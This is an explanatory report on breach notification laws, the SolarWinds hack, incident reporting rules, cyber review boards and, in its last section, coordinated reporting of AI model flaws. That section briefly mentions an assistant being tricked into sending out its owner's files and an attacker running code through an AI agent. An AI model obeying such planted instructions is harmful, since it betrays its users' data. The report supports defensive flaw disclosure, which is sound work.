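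Insurers also have records of claims, which most researchers lack. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers about their precautions with their later claims. Hardening (removing unneeded features and changing unsafe default settings) had the strongest link to fewer incidents. Requiring a second proof of identity helped mainly when a company applied it to all its important systems, which Target had not done. The clients reported their own precautions, and Marsh did not assign those precautions at random, so the study cannot show how much hardening would help a company that adopted it only because of this finding.

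## The ChoicePoint breach and laws that require telling victims

Edwards and his colleagues could study a decade of American data breaches largely because state laws had forced companies to disclose them. California passed the first of these laws, SB 1386, in September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

### What California required

The law covered state agencies and any business that held computerised personal information about Californians, even if the business was based elsewhere. If an unauthorised person acquired the information, or the business had good reason to think so, the business had to tell the people concerned. Personal information meant a name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or an account number and the code needed to use it. At first, a dental clinic that lost only names and medical histories didn't have to tell anyone, but California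 later added medical information to the list.

The law required a business to give notice "without unreasonable delay" but set no deadline in days. The business could wait if the police asked it to, or while it worked out what the intruder had taken.

California's original law did not require a business to report the theft of encrypted data, which is normally useless without the key. This exemption gave companies a reason to encrypt, but it applied even if the thief also took the key. Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022) shows that the state has since closed this gap.

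The legislature passed SB 1386 almost unanimously, according to FindLaw's *California Raises the Bar on Data Security and Privacy*. A security standard would have been harder to pass, because legislators would have had to set rules for every shop, bank and hospital, update them as technology changed, and pay inspectors. A duty to disclose left security decisions to each company and cost little unless data was stolen. Opponents would also have had to argue that customers should not know about a theft of their own data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) quotes Joe Simitian, who helped introduce the bill, as saying that a new legislator cares a great deal about whether a bill is likely to pass. His colleagues also had a personal interest, because in April 2002 an intruder got into a payroll database covering about 265,000 state employees,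 including the legislators, and the state took weeks to tell them.

### The criminals who became customers

ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, sold personal records to insurers, other businesses and government agencies. Criminals set up about 50 fictitious companies, and ChoicePoint's customer checks failed to catch them, so it sold them credit reports and Social Security numbers. The company stressed that nobody had hacked its network, according to Insurance Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005).

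ChoicePoint learned of the fraud in October 2004, but Californians did not receive letters until February 2005, according to InformationWeek's *Law Requires ChoicePoint to Disclose Fraud*. The sheriff's department had asked for a delay, and a company spokesman could not tell the Los Angeles Times whether ChoicePoint had objected.

The first letters went to about 35,000 people, all in California. Schneier wrote in *ChoicePoint* that the company at first refused to notify anyone else because no law required it. Other states protested, and ChoicePoint soon announced another 110,000 letters. SecurityInfoWatch's *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005) reports that the company said it changed its mind after investigators told it the fraud ring was national. That may be true, but ChoicePoint sold records on people in every state, so it had little reason to think all the victims lived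 in California.

In 2006 ChoicePoint settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million to victims, and to have outside auditors check its security every other year until 2026. The FTC had accused it of handling records badly, so the penalty did not come from SB 1386, although that law had brought the case to light. The FTC later counted more than 163,000 people whose data the criminals had obtained and at least 800 cases of identity theft. The attorneys general of 44 states reached their own agreement with the company in 2007, according to Claims Journal (2007). In 2009 the FTC charged ChoicePoint with breaking the 2006 order and made it send people cheques for $18.17 each, to compensate them for time they might have spent checking their credit.

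Eight states passed notification laws that took effect in 2005, and 19 more followed in 2006. By 2018 every state had one (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*). Some laws require notice whenever a stranger acquires the data, while others excuse a company that concludes the theft is unlikely to harm anyone. Some also require companies to notify the state's attorney general or credit bureaus.

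### Telling regulators and investors

Later laws gave the first notice to people other than the victims. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule for public companies in July 2023.

| | California's law | GDPR | US securities rule, as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | Theft of listed kinds of personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | An incident that a reasonable investor would consider important |
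| Who hears first | The people concerned | The data protection regulator | Investors, through a public filing |
| Deadline | 30 days from discovery, since January 2026 | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material |

A European dental clinic that discovers a data theft has 72 hours to tell its regulator. It can send what it knows and add details later. It must also tell patients if the theft puts them at high risk, as the theft of medical histories probably would. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches.

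The securities rule can cover an attack that stops a factory without exposing anyone's data. The four-day deadline starts only when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must not delay that decision unreasonably, but outsiders can't easily tell when it should have decided. Separate laws on reporting attacks to government security agencies still apply.

### Whether identity theft fell

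Requiring notices might reduce harm if victims use them to protect themselves, or if companies improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending them. Regulators and researchers might also learn from the notices how to prevent other thefts. Most studies have measured the rate of identity theft, which reflects the first two effects together.

States adopted their laws at different times, so Romanosky and colleagues could compare them. They counted identity theft reports to the FTC from each state in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. They then compared the change after a state's law took effect with the change in states without one over the same period, allowing for income, unemployment, population and other fraud. For example, if reports rose 10 percent in a state with a new law and 16 percent elsewhere, they would estimate that the law reduced reports by about 5 percent.

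Their 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect, according to HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). A later draft, using data up to 2009, estimated a reduction of 5.7 percent, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. The published version gives 6.1 percent.

These figures come from victims' reports, and many victims never file one. A new law may also make people more likely to report identity theft, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting newspaper articles on the subject.

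The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The laws mainly concern data stolen from organisations, but the FTC's figures include identity thefts that began with a lost wallet or stolen post. In one survey the researchers cite, companies were the source of 35 percent of identity fraud. If the laws affected only those cases, a 5.7 percent fall in the total would mean they prevented about one in six of them. In another survey, 12 percent of victims traced the theft to a company and 56 percent did not know the cause. If 12 percent were the true share, the laws would have prevented almost half of those cases, which is hard to believe.

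Later studies disagree about whether the reduction lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a reduction from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change from 2005 to 2019. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) found a slight reduction in data from 2005 to 2017.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined the laws' provisions separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights so that the average matched the state's rate of identity theft reports before adoption. He then measured how much the two rates differed afterward.

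| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| The state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| A right for victims to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice when a thief takes encrypted data and its key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches a company considers harmless | +4.9% |

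The results behind these averages vary widely between states, and some of the comparisons matched poorly even before the provision took effect. A state that adds one provision may also add others or enforce its law more strictly, so the table cannot show exactly what each provision would do alone. Still, the table suggests that notice to a regulator or credit agency, which has staff to act on it, can achieve more than a letter to a customer.

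### What victims do with a letter

A person who learns that a thief has his Social Security number can ask for a credit freeze, which stops lenders from checking his credit record and so usually keeps anyone from opening a new account in his name. The freeze does not protect his existing accounts. A patient whose medical history has been copied has even fewer options.

Few people who receive breach notices seem to act on them. Romanosky and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent of the people ChoicePoint notified used the free credit monitoring it offered. In an FTC survey, 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored notification letters. A higher share of respondents to a 2008 survey, 47 percent, used free or subsidised monitoring, but 77 percent said they were worried about their data.

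Ignoring a letter can be sensible if most stolen records are never misused. But in a Berkeley law clinic's survey cited by Santa Clara County (2011), about 28 percent of recipients did not understand the possible consequences after reading the letter.

### Whether companies fear the publicity

One study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that share prices fell by 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a breach and soon recovered. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach disclosed in 2007, but its quarterly profits were 47 percent higher a year later.

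Customers may not punish a company for a breach either. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, studied Home Depot, an American chain of hardware shops, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. They compared 188 shops within three miles of a branch of its rival Lowe's with 114 that were farther away, reasoning that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to go. They found no sign that the shops near a Lowe's lost business, based on 20 weeks of debit card sales through one large bank.

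That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error on sales runs from a fall of about 16 percent to a rise of about 19 percent, so the study could have missed a substantial loss. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The method would also miss any loss that affected every shop equally.

The evidence on what companies did about security is better. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) tracked 213,810 organisations using old copies of their websites, which often record the version of the software running the site. After SB 1386, organisations based in California ran software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. The software was typically more than a year and a half old, so this was an improvement of only about 2 percent. He also cites a study by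 Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more data in states whose laws exempted encrypted data.

Vaaler and Greenwood tested whether notification laws reduced breaches and found no change in their number or size. But researchers learn of many breaches only because a law requires notice. If a new law cuts the true number from 100 to 80 but raises the share that becomes public from half to three-quarters, the number of known breaches rises from 50 to 60. Other researchers, using the same differences in when states passed their laws, have reported a drop in breaches, so the question remains open.

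### What outsiders learn

The gain in information about breaches is easier to show. Vaaler and Greenwood took their breach counts from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that has collected public reports since 2005. California and five other states publish online the notices they receive.

Researchers can use the records to count thefts, but the records are poor evidence on how to prevent them, because notices rarely explain how the intruder got in. Massachusetts forbids companies from telling customers how a breach happened or how many people it involved. Researchers therefore often cannot tell whether prompt patching would have stopped a theft.

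### Too many letters, too vague or too late

Fred Cate, a law professor, warned in 2005 that people who received too many notices would stop reading them. The fall in identity theft that appears in the early years and then fades would fit his warning, though it could have other causes. Kesari's finding that reports of identity theft rose where companies had to announce even breaches they considered harmless would also fit. Kesari considered whether the extra notices had only made people more likely to report identity theft, but found little evidence for it.

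One remedy is to require notice only when harm is likely. This cuts the number of letters, but the company that lost the data then decides whether anyone needs to know. Florida reduces the risk of a self-serving decision by making the company send its written reasoning to the state.

California has tried to make the letters to victims clearer. Since 2012 it has specified what they must contain and required companies to send the attorney general a copy if a breach affects more than 500 Californians. Since 2016 the letters have also had to use standard headings for what happened and what the recipient can do.

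A deadline limits how long a company can wait to tell victims. Under California's current 30-day limit, ChoicePoint would have had to write to them in November 2004 unless the police asked it to wait. With a short deadline, though, some letters go out before the company knows what the thief took. Deadlines also do little to stop a company from deliberately hiding a breach. That requires a penalty large enough to deter it. Uber, which hid its 2016 breach for about a year, paid the states $148 million in 2018.

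Other proposals depend less on the recipient acting on a notice. Kesari suggests automatically enrolling victims in identity protection services, so that people who never open the letter still get some help. Vaaler and Greenwood want a federal law with an expert body that would set security standards and publish breach data in a form the public can use. Kesari warns that a federal law that copied only the basic duty to notify would add little and could stop states from trying stronger provisions.

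## After SolarWinds: reporting to government and independent investigation

In December 2020 the American government learned from FireEye, a security company, that intruders had been inside its departments for months. FireEye had found the same intruders in its own network and chose to tell the government. State breach laws cover stolen personal data, but FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, wrote in *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc* (2021) that he knew of no general law requiring security companies to tell the government about threats. By March 2022 the United States had a law on reporting attacks to the government and a board to investigate the worst ones.

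### The poisoned update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program for monitoring an organisation's network. Intruders got into SolarWinds and altered the process that turned Orion's source code into the finished product, so reading the source code would not have revealed the change. Mandia described the attack in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The intruders tested their method with harmless code in October 2019, and the real backdoor went out in an update the following March. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it, and those who installed updates promptly were exposed first. The intruders went further into only a small share of these networks, including those of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The American government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

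FireEye's analysts noticed the intrusion when someone registered an unfamiliar device to approve logins to an account, according to Duo. Almost 100 investigators traced the intrusion to a server running Orion but could trace it no further. They took the program apart and searched 50,000 lines of code to find the backdoor, a FireEye executive says in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). Mandia had already warned the NSA about the intrusion just before Thanksgiving. FireEye announced its own breach on 8 December, and the SolarWinds compromise became public on 13 December.

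Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate committee, asked whether the country would "still be in the dark today" if FireEye had kept quiet. But the government had missed an earlier chance to discover the breach. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the Justice Department had spotted odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020. The department asked FireEye's investigators and SolarWinds for help, but neither worked out what was wrong. The department says it also told CISA at the time. If so, the right agency had a report six months before FireEye's disclosure, but nobody there could connect it to anything else.

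In 2012 Congress failed to pass a bill that would have required companies to report breaches to the government and their customers, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge breach notification law in wake of Russia SolarWinds hack* (2021). After SolarWinds, some companies asked for such a requirement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that "silence reigns" when companies are hacked, as quoted in The Hill's *Microsoft, FireEye push for breach reporting rules after SolarWinds hack*. Mandia wanted the reports to be confidential because companies would otherwise avoid reporting for fear of lawsuits. The proposal became more urgent in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days.

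### What the reporting act requires

President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It requires organisations in critical industries to tell CISA about a serious attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to decide which organisations and attacks the law would cover.

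CISA's proposal of April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, banking, health care and transport, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It leaves out most small businesses, so a dental clinic would usually be exempt, but it covers some organisations whatever their size. A covered organisation would have to report an incident that involved any of the following:

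- a substantial loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability of information or systems
- a serious effect on the safety or resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business or services
- unauthorised access through a supplier, such as a cloud provider or the maker of a poisoned update

SolarWinds' customers could have met the fourth test even if the intruders had only read their files. An attempt that a firewall stopped would not count, and neither would an authorised penetration test.

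The act protects what companies report, much as Mandia had asked. Regulators cannot punish a company on the basis of its report alone, the public cannot obtain the report under freedom-of-information law, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot use it as evidence. If a company does not report an attack it should have, CISA can ask it for information and, if it does not answer within 72 hours, issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand. CISA can then pass what it obtains to prosecutors and regulators, so a company that hides an attack risks losing the act's protection.

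### Why the rule is late

Many companies told CISA that the proposal covered too many organisations and incidents. They also objected to the deadlines, the cost of keeping records for two years after a report and, above all, duplicate reporting. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) counts 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors among the covered organisations. These contractors already report attacks to the Pentagon. A publicly traded contractor would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, 72 hours to tell CISA, and four business days to tell investors after deciding that the attack was material. In 2023 DHS, CISA's parent department, counted 45 federal reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies.

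The proposal would let a report to another agency satisfy CIRCIA, but only if that agency has agreed to share substantially similar information with CISA. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) notes that each company would have to check whether such an agreement applied. The complaint about duplication is therefore strong, but the complaint about time is weaker because a company can send what it knows after three days and add to it later.

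CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026. It had planned public meetings for that spring, but a gap in the department's funding delayed them until June, when more than 1,200 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA missed its September target too, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November and that the duties had not taken effect. Sean Cairncross, who was national cyber director until November, had said in September that a lot of attention had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements. Companies cannot check whether it does, because the government has not published the text.

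CISA may also struggle to use the reports. In 2024 it expected more than 200,000 of them by 2033, or roughly 70 a day. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) reports a statement at a congressional hearing in November 2026 that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The White House says CISA has since added more than 200 people and will hire 400 more. The agency has also rewritten its voluntary reporting form to use the categories in ATT&CK, Mitre's list of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can see when separate victims describe the same campaign. That might have helped with the Justice Department's odd traffic in 2020, if analysts had had time to compare the reports.

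### One ransomware attack under three laws

The European Union has two such sets of deadlines in force. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into their laws by October 2024, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties for manufacturers have applied since September 2026 and cover products already on sale.

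Suppose CIRCIA's rule has taken effect as proposed, and criminals use an unknown flaw in Paperbarn to attack a company that owns hospitals in Ohio and Belgium. Ignoring time zones, events run as follows:

- At 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, staff at both hospitals realise that ransomware has locked their files.
- At 15:00 on Tuesday, Marlow confirms that the attackers used a flaw in Paperbarn.
- At 14:00 on Wednesday, the Ohio hospital pays the ransom.
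- On Monday 8 March, Marlow releases a patch.

| Latest time to report | Law | Who reports | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 10:00 | NIS2 | Belgian hospital | Early warning |
| Wednesday 3 March, 15:00 | Cyber Resilience Act | Marlow | Early warning |
| Thursday 4 March, 10:00 | NIS2 | Belgian hospital | Initial assessment |
| Thursday 4 March, 10:00 | CIRCIA | Ohio hospital | Incident report |
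| Thursday 4 March, 14:00 | CIRCIA | Ohio hospital | Ransom report |
| Friday 5 March, 15:00 | Cyber Resilience Act | Marlow | Initial assessment |
| Monday 22 March | Cyber Resilience Act | Marlow | Final report, 14 days after the patch |
| 4 April | NIS2 | Belgian hospital | Final report, a month after the initial assessment |

The Ohio hospital could combine its two reports if it sent them by 10:00 on Thursday. Marlow must also tell affected customers, and the hospitals would have separate duties to tell patients whose records the criminals copied. CIRCIA has no equivalent to Marlow's duty to report a flaw that attackers are using against its customers.

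Marlow reports once, through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cyber agency. Marlow chooses the national response team of the country where it makes its main decisions about product security, and that team passes the report to the other countries where Paperbarn is on sale. If it picks the wrong country, it may have to start again, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The Belgian hospital reports separately to its national authority under NIS2.

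From Wednesday to the following Monday, several governments could know about a flaw in Paperbarn that has no patch. More than 50 security experts objected to this in an open letter in October 2023, when the act was still a draft. They feared that intelligence agencies would use the reports for spying, or that intruders would steal them. China's two-day rule raised a similar worry, but the European duty is narrower. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that it covers only flaws that somebody has maliciously exploited. At least one attacker therefore already knows about every flaw that companies must report. In exceptional cases, Marlow can also limit what ENISA sees at first. Neither safeguard would help much if somebody broke into the reporting system.

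### A board modelled on crash investigators

A government can learn from reports that attacks are happening, but someone still has to investigate why they succeeded. After an air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause, publishes it and recommends changes, and leaves courts to decide who should pay. Warner asked at the SolarWinds hearing whether computer security needed something similar. In May 2021 President Biden ordered DHS to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in February 2022.

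The board could have up to 20 part-time members. About half came from agencies such as the FBI, the NSA and CISA, and the rest from companies and other private organisations. Rob Silvers, a senior DHS official, was the chair and Heather Adkins of Google was his deputy. Katie Moussouris, the bounty expert who later criticised Gold Eagle, was one of the first members. Unlike the NTSB, the board had no full-time investigators and no power to demand documents, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

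Its first report, in July 2022, covered the flaw in Log4j. The second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included several teenagers. Lapsus$ had broken into companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber, mostly without rare exploits. Its members bribed employees, tricked help desks, and persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers to phones the group controlled, which then received the victims' login codes. The board advised companies to stop sending login codes by text message and asked regulators to make phone companies check number transfers more carefully. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules on these transfers three months later, though it had proposed them in 2021.

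### The review of Microsoft

In June 2023 an analyst at the State Department noticed unusual access to the department's email. The department detected it only because it paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs and had written its own alarm to search them. Chinese spies had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador in Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

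They got in with a stolen signing key. When somebody logs in to Microsoft's mail service, the service issues a token, a small file that proves who the person is, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a valid token for any account without knowing a password. The board's report, released in April 2024, traced the intrusion to a series of mistakes:

- Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so after a replacement caused a large outage. Nobody built an automatic system, and no alarm warned that old keys were still in use.
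- The key was meant only for personal accounts. A change to Microsoft's software in 2018 led its mail servers to accept the key for business and government accounts too.
- Microsoft did not notice the theft of the key or the forged tokens. A customer had to tell it.

The board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company wrote that the spies had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In November Microsoft told the board it had since found no evidence that any dump contained the key, but it left the original explanation online until March 2024. It still did not know how the spies had obtained the key.

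Other large cloud companies told the board that they replaced keys automatically or had controls to limit the damage from a stolen one. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud providers and the government. The board also cited Bill Gates's 2002 memo and suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements.

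Smith told a House committee in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had told staff a month earlier to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its top managers' pay to security. Microsoft began replacing signing keys automatically and storing them in hardware that makes them harder to copy. It also gave more customers free access to the detailed logs.

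The board was only partly responsible for these changes. Before its report came out, Microsoft had agreed in July 2023 to release more logs and had started its main security programme that November. The report increased the pressure on Microsoft by contradicting the company's own account and giving Congress a list of questions. It is harder to know whether Microsoft's customers are safer, because most of the evidence of progress comes from the company.

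### The dismissal and the criticisms

In late 2024 the board began reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign in which hackers had broken into several American telephone companies and collected calls and messages, including those of politicians. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, saying it was ending the misuse of resources. The board never published a review of Salt Typhoon. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

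The government could end the board's work with a letter because the board existed only by executive order. DHS's draft *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established it by statute, but Congress did not pass it.

Before the dismissal, critics had also objected that some members worked for companies that competed with the subject of a review, sold to it or might be reviewed next. Defenders replied that most people who understand these systems work in the industry, and that members could withdraw from a case, as Adkins did from the Microsoft review because Google is a rival. The Microsoft report was severe, which is good evidence that the board could criticise a powerful company. It is weaker evidence that the board was fair, since Microsoft could point out that its rivals supplied the practices it was measured against.

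The board also never reviewed SolarWinds, although Biden's order had made that its first task. Officials had it review Log4j instead, saying that government and industry had already studied SolarWinds closely. ProPublica argued in 2024 that a proper review could have exposed, years before the 2023 intrusion, weaknesses in Microsoft's products that the Russian spies had used to move through victims' networks. The spies in 2023 used a different weakness, so a review might not have stopped them. But the officials' reason is unconvincing, because most of the earlier studies covered how the attack worked and how agencies responded, and the NTSB investigates a crash even if the airline has already done so.

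The board also could not show how often its lack of subpoena power mattered. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because refusing would have looked worse. A smaller, lesser-known company might have declined.

### Australia's board and two American bills

Australia established its Cyber Incident Review Board under the Cyber Security Act of 2024. The board reviews serious incidents after the immediate response is over, and its reports may not assign blame or help anyone decide who is liable. It first asks a company for documents. If the company refuses, the board can demand them under threat of a fine. Companies get some protection against the use of that material in legal proceedings.

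Australia's board is less independent than the NTSB because a minister must approve the terms of each review. A government could therefore stop the board from reviewing one of the government's own embarrassing failures, though it could not abolish the board without Parliament's approval.

Two American bills would also each create a permanent board to investigate cyber incidents. Senator Edward Markey's bill, from September 2026, would set up an independent board that could issue subpoenas and take anonymous reports of near misses (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). A bipartisan bill introduced in the House on 18 November would put a board inside CISA (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). Both bills would cover attacks that involve AI.

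| Board | Legal basis | Members | Can it demand evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Law | Five, full-time | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Up to 20, part-time | No |
| Australia's board | Law | A chair and two to six others | Documents only |
| Markey's proposed board | Bill | Five | Yes |

A board inside CISA would be poorly placed to investigate CISA's own part in an incident, such as the report it is said to have received from the Justice Department in 2020. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

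### Why victims avoid writing down what went wrong

Investigators need records, and companies often avoid creating them. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that companies often call a lawyer first after an attack, and the lawyer then hires the technical investigators. American courts usually let a company keep secret its communications with lawyers and the documents it prepares for a lawsuit. If a lawyer directs the investigation, the company has a better chance of keeping the results from customers who sue.

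Target's lawyers used this approach after the 2013 theft. Verizon ran one investigation for the card companies and a separate one to help the lawyers, and in 2015 a judge let Target keep most of the second one secret. Capital One, an American bank, tried the same after a breach in 2019, but a court ordered it to hand over its investigators' report, partly because the bank had already hired the same firm for ordinary security work and had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

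Schwarcz and his co-authors found that, in response to such rulings, lawyers often tell investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations. In court, a list of things to fix looks like a list of things the company neglected. Some lawyers also limit which employees may see the findings, so the engineers who have to repair the network may never read them. Insurers, who could compare hundreds of attacks and learn which precautions work, often get little in writing.

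The interviews do not measure how many attacks this secrecy has caused, and people who agree to talk about a problem may be the ones it bothers most. Lawyers can also fairly reply that companies might order even fewer frank reports if every one became evidence against the company that paid for it. A legislature could remove part of the conflict by protecting honest investigations, whether or not a lawyer runs them, while leaving the underlying facts available to the courts.

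CIRCIA protects the report that a company sends to CISA and any documents written solely to prepare it, but not a longer internal account of what went wrong. The Ohio hospital could meet both of its deadlines and still have no written explanation of why the attack succeeded.

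## Reporting flaws in AI models

An AI flaw is any behaviour of an AI system that causes or permits unacceptable harm, even if no intruder is involved. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, or a stranger might trick an assistant into sending out its owner's files. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose models, but those who found flaws often didn't know whom to tell. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), some reports were emailed to the developer and disappeared, while others went straight onto social media.

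### The proposal to copy three practices

In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors proposed that AI developers copy three practices from computer security: a standard report form, disclosure programmes with bounties, and safe harbors for researchers. They also proposed a coordination centre for flaws that affect many developers.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel object that many companies offer only an email address for reporting flaws. They want people who find flaws to be able to report them anonymously and stay in touch while the developer fixes them. They also want bounties, many of which pay only for security flaws, to cover safety flaws.

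Safe harbors matter because research may require reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which developers' terms of service may forbid. Under the proposal, a developer could sue only if it had evidence that the researcher broke its testing rules. Stanford HAI adds that researchers also need protection from losing their accounts. Vera could test Paperbarn on her own machine without Marlow's approval, but many AI models run only on the developer's servers, so a banned researcher can't test them.

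The co-authors include people at HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which make money from bounties, and at Google and Microsoft, which would receive many of the reports. Their support shows that the plan appeals to both sides, but not that it would work.

### One report, field by field

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that puts the report form into practice. To see how it works, suppose Marlow adds a document-summarising assistant to Paperbarn, using a model it rents from a larger company, Orrin. A town council has voted against painting its park benches green. The council's clerk asks for a summary of the minutes, and the assistant says the motion passed. She repeats the request 100 times and gets the same mistake 12 times.

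The website first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The clerk answers no to all three questions, so the site classifies her report as a hazard, something that could lead to harm later.

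| Field | The clerk's entry | How the recipient uses it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Paperbarn's assistant, version 3, through the website | To test the right product and model |
| Time and session | 4 May at 10:12, with the session number | To find the conversation in its logs |
| Description | The summary says a defeated motion passed | To understand the mistake |
| How to reproduce it | The minutes and her exact request | To repeat the test |
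| Frequency | 12 mistakes in 100 tries | To decide how many tries it needs |
| Policy violated | Marlow's promise of accurate summaries | To send the report to the right team |
| Harm | False information, minor for one reader but worse across many councils | To set its priority |
| People affected | Council staff and residents | To judge who needs a warning |
| Disclosure | Not yet public; she plans to publish in 90 days | To know how long it has |

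People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the website requires six fields and offers up to 30. Reporters can leave out how often the flaw occurs and the steps to reproduce it, although a developer would struggle to check the clerk's report without this information.

Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting systems. The systems had from 7 to 53 fields, only three accepted anonymous reports, and only two asked whether the flaw was already public. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their site is meant to send one report to all of them. When it launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Nobody had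 yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs.

### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 64 percent had some way to report a flaw. About 40 percent ran a bounty, 16 percent had a programme without rewards, and the rest of that group gave only a contact address. Only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI flaws, compared with 48 percent among companies that provide models.

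The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles.

| Profile | Companies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 encourage and explain AI reports, 29 add AI to an ordinary policy, and 8 take AI reports through a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 | They accept reports but have not updated their policies for AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no reporting channel, and 7 refuse AI reports |

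Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the nine companies that encourage AI reports. "Restrictive" is a harsh label for the 96 companies without a channel, since they take no reports of ordinary flaws either, and some may be young firms that haven't set one up. Companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, had such a policy but had repaired a flaw that let an attacker run code through its AI agent.

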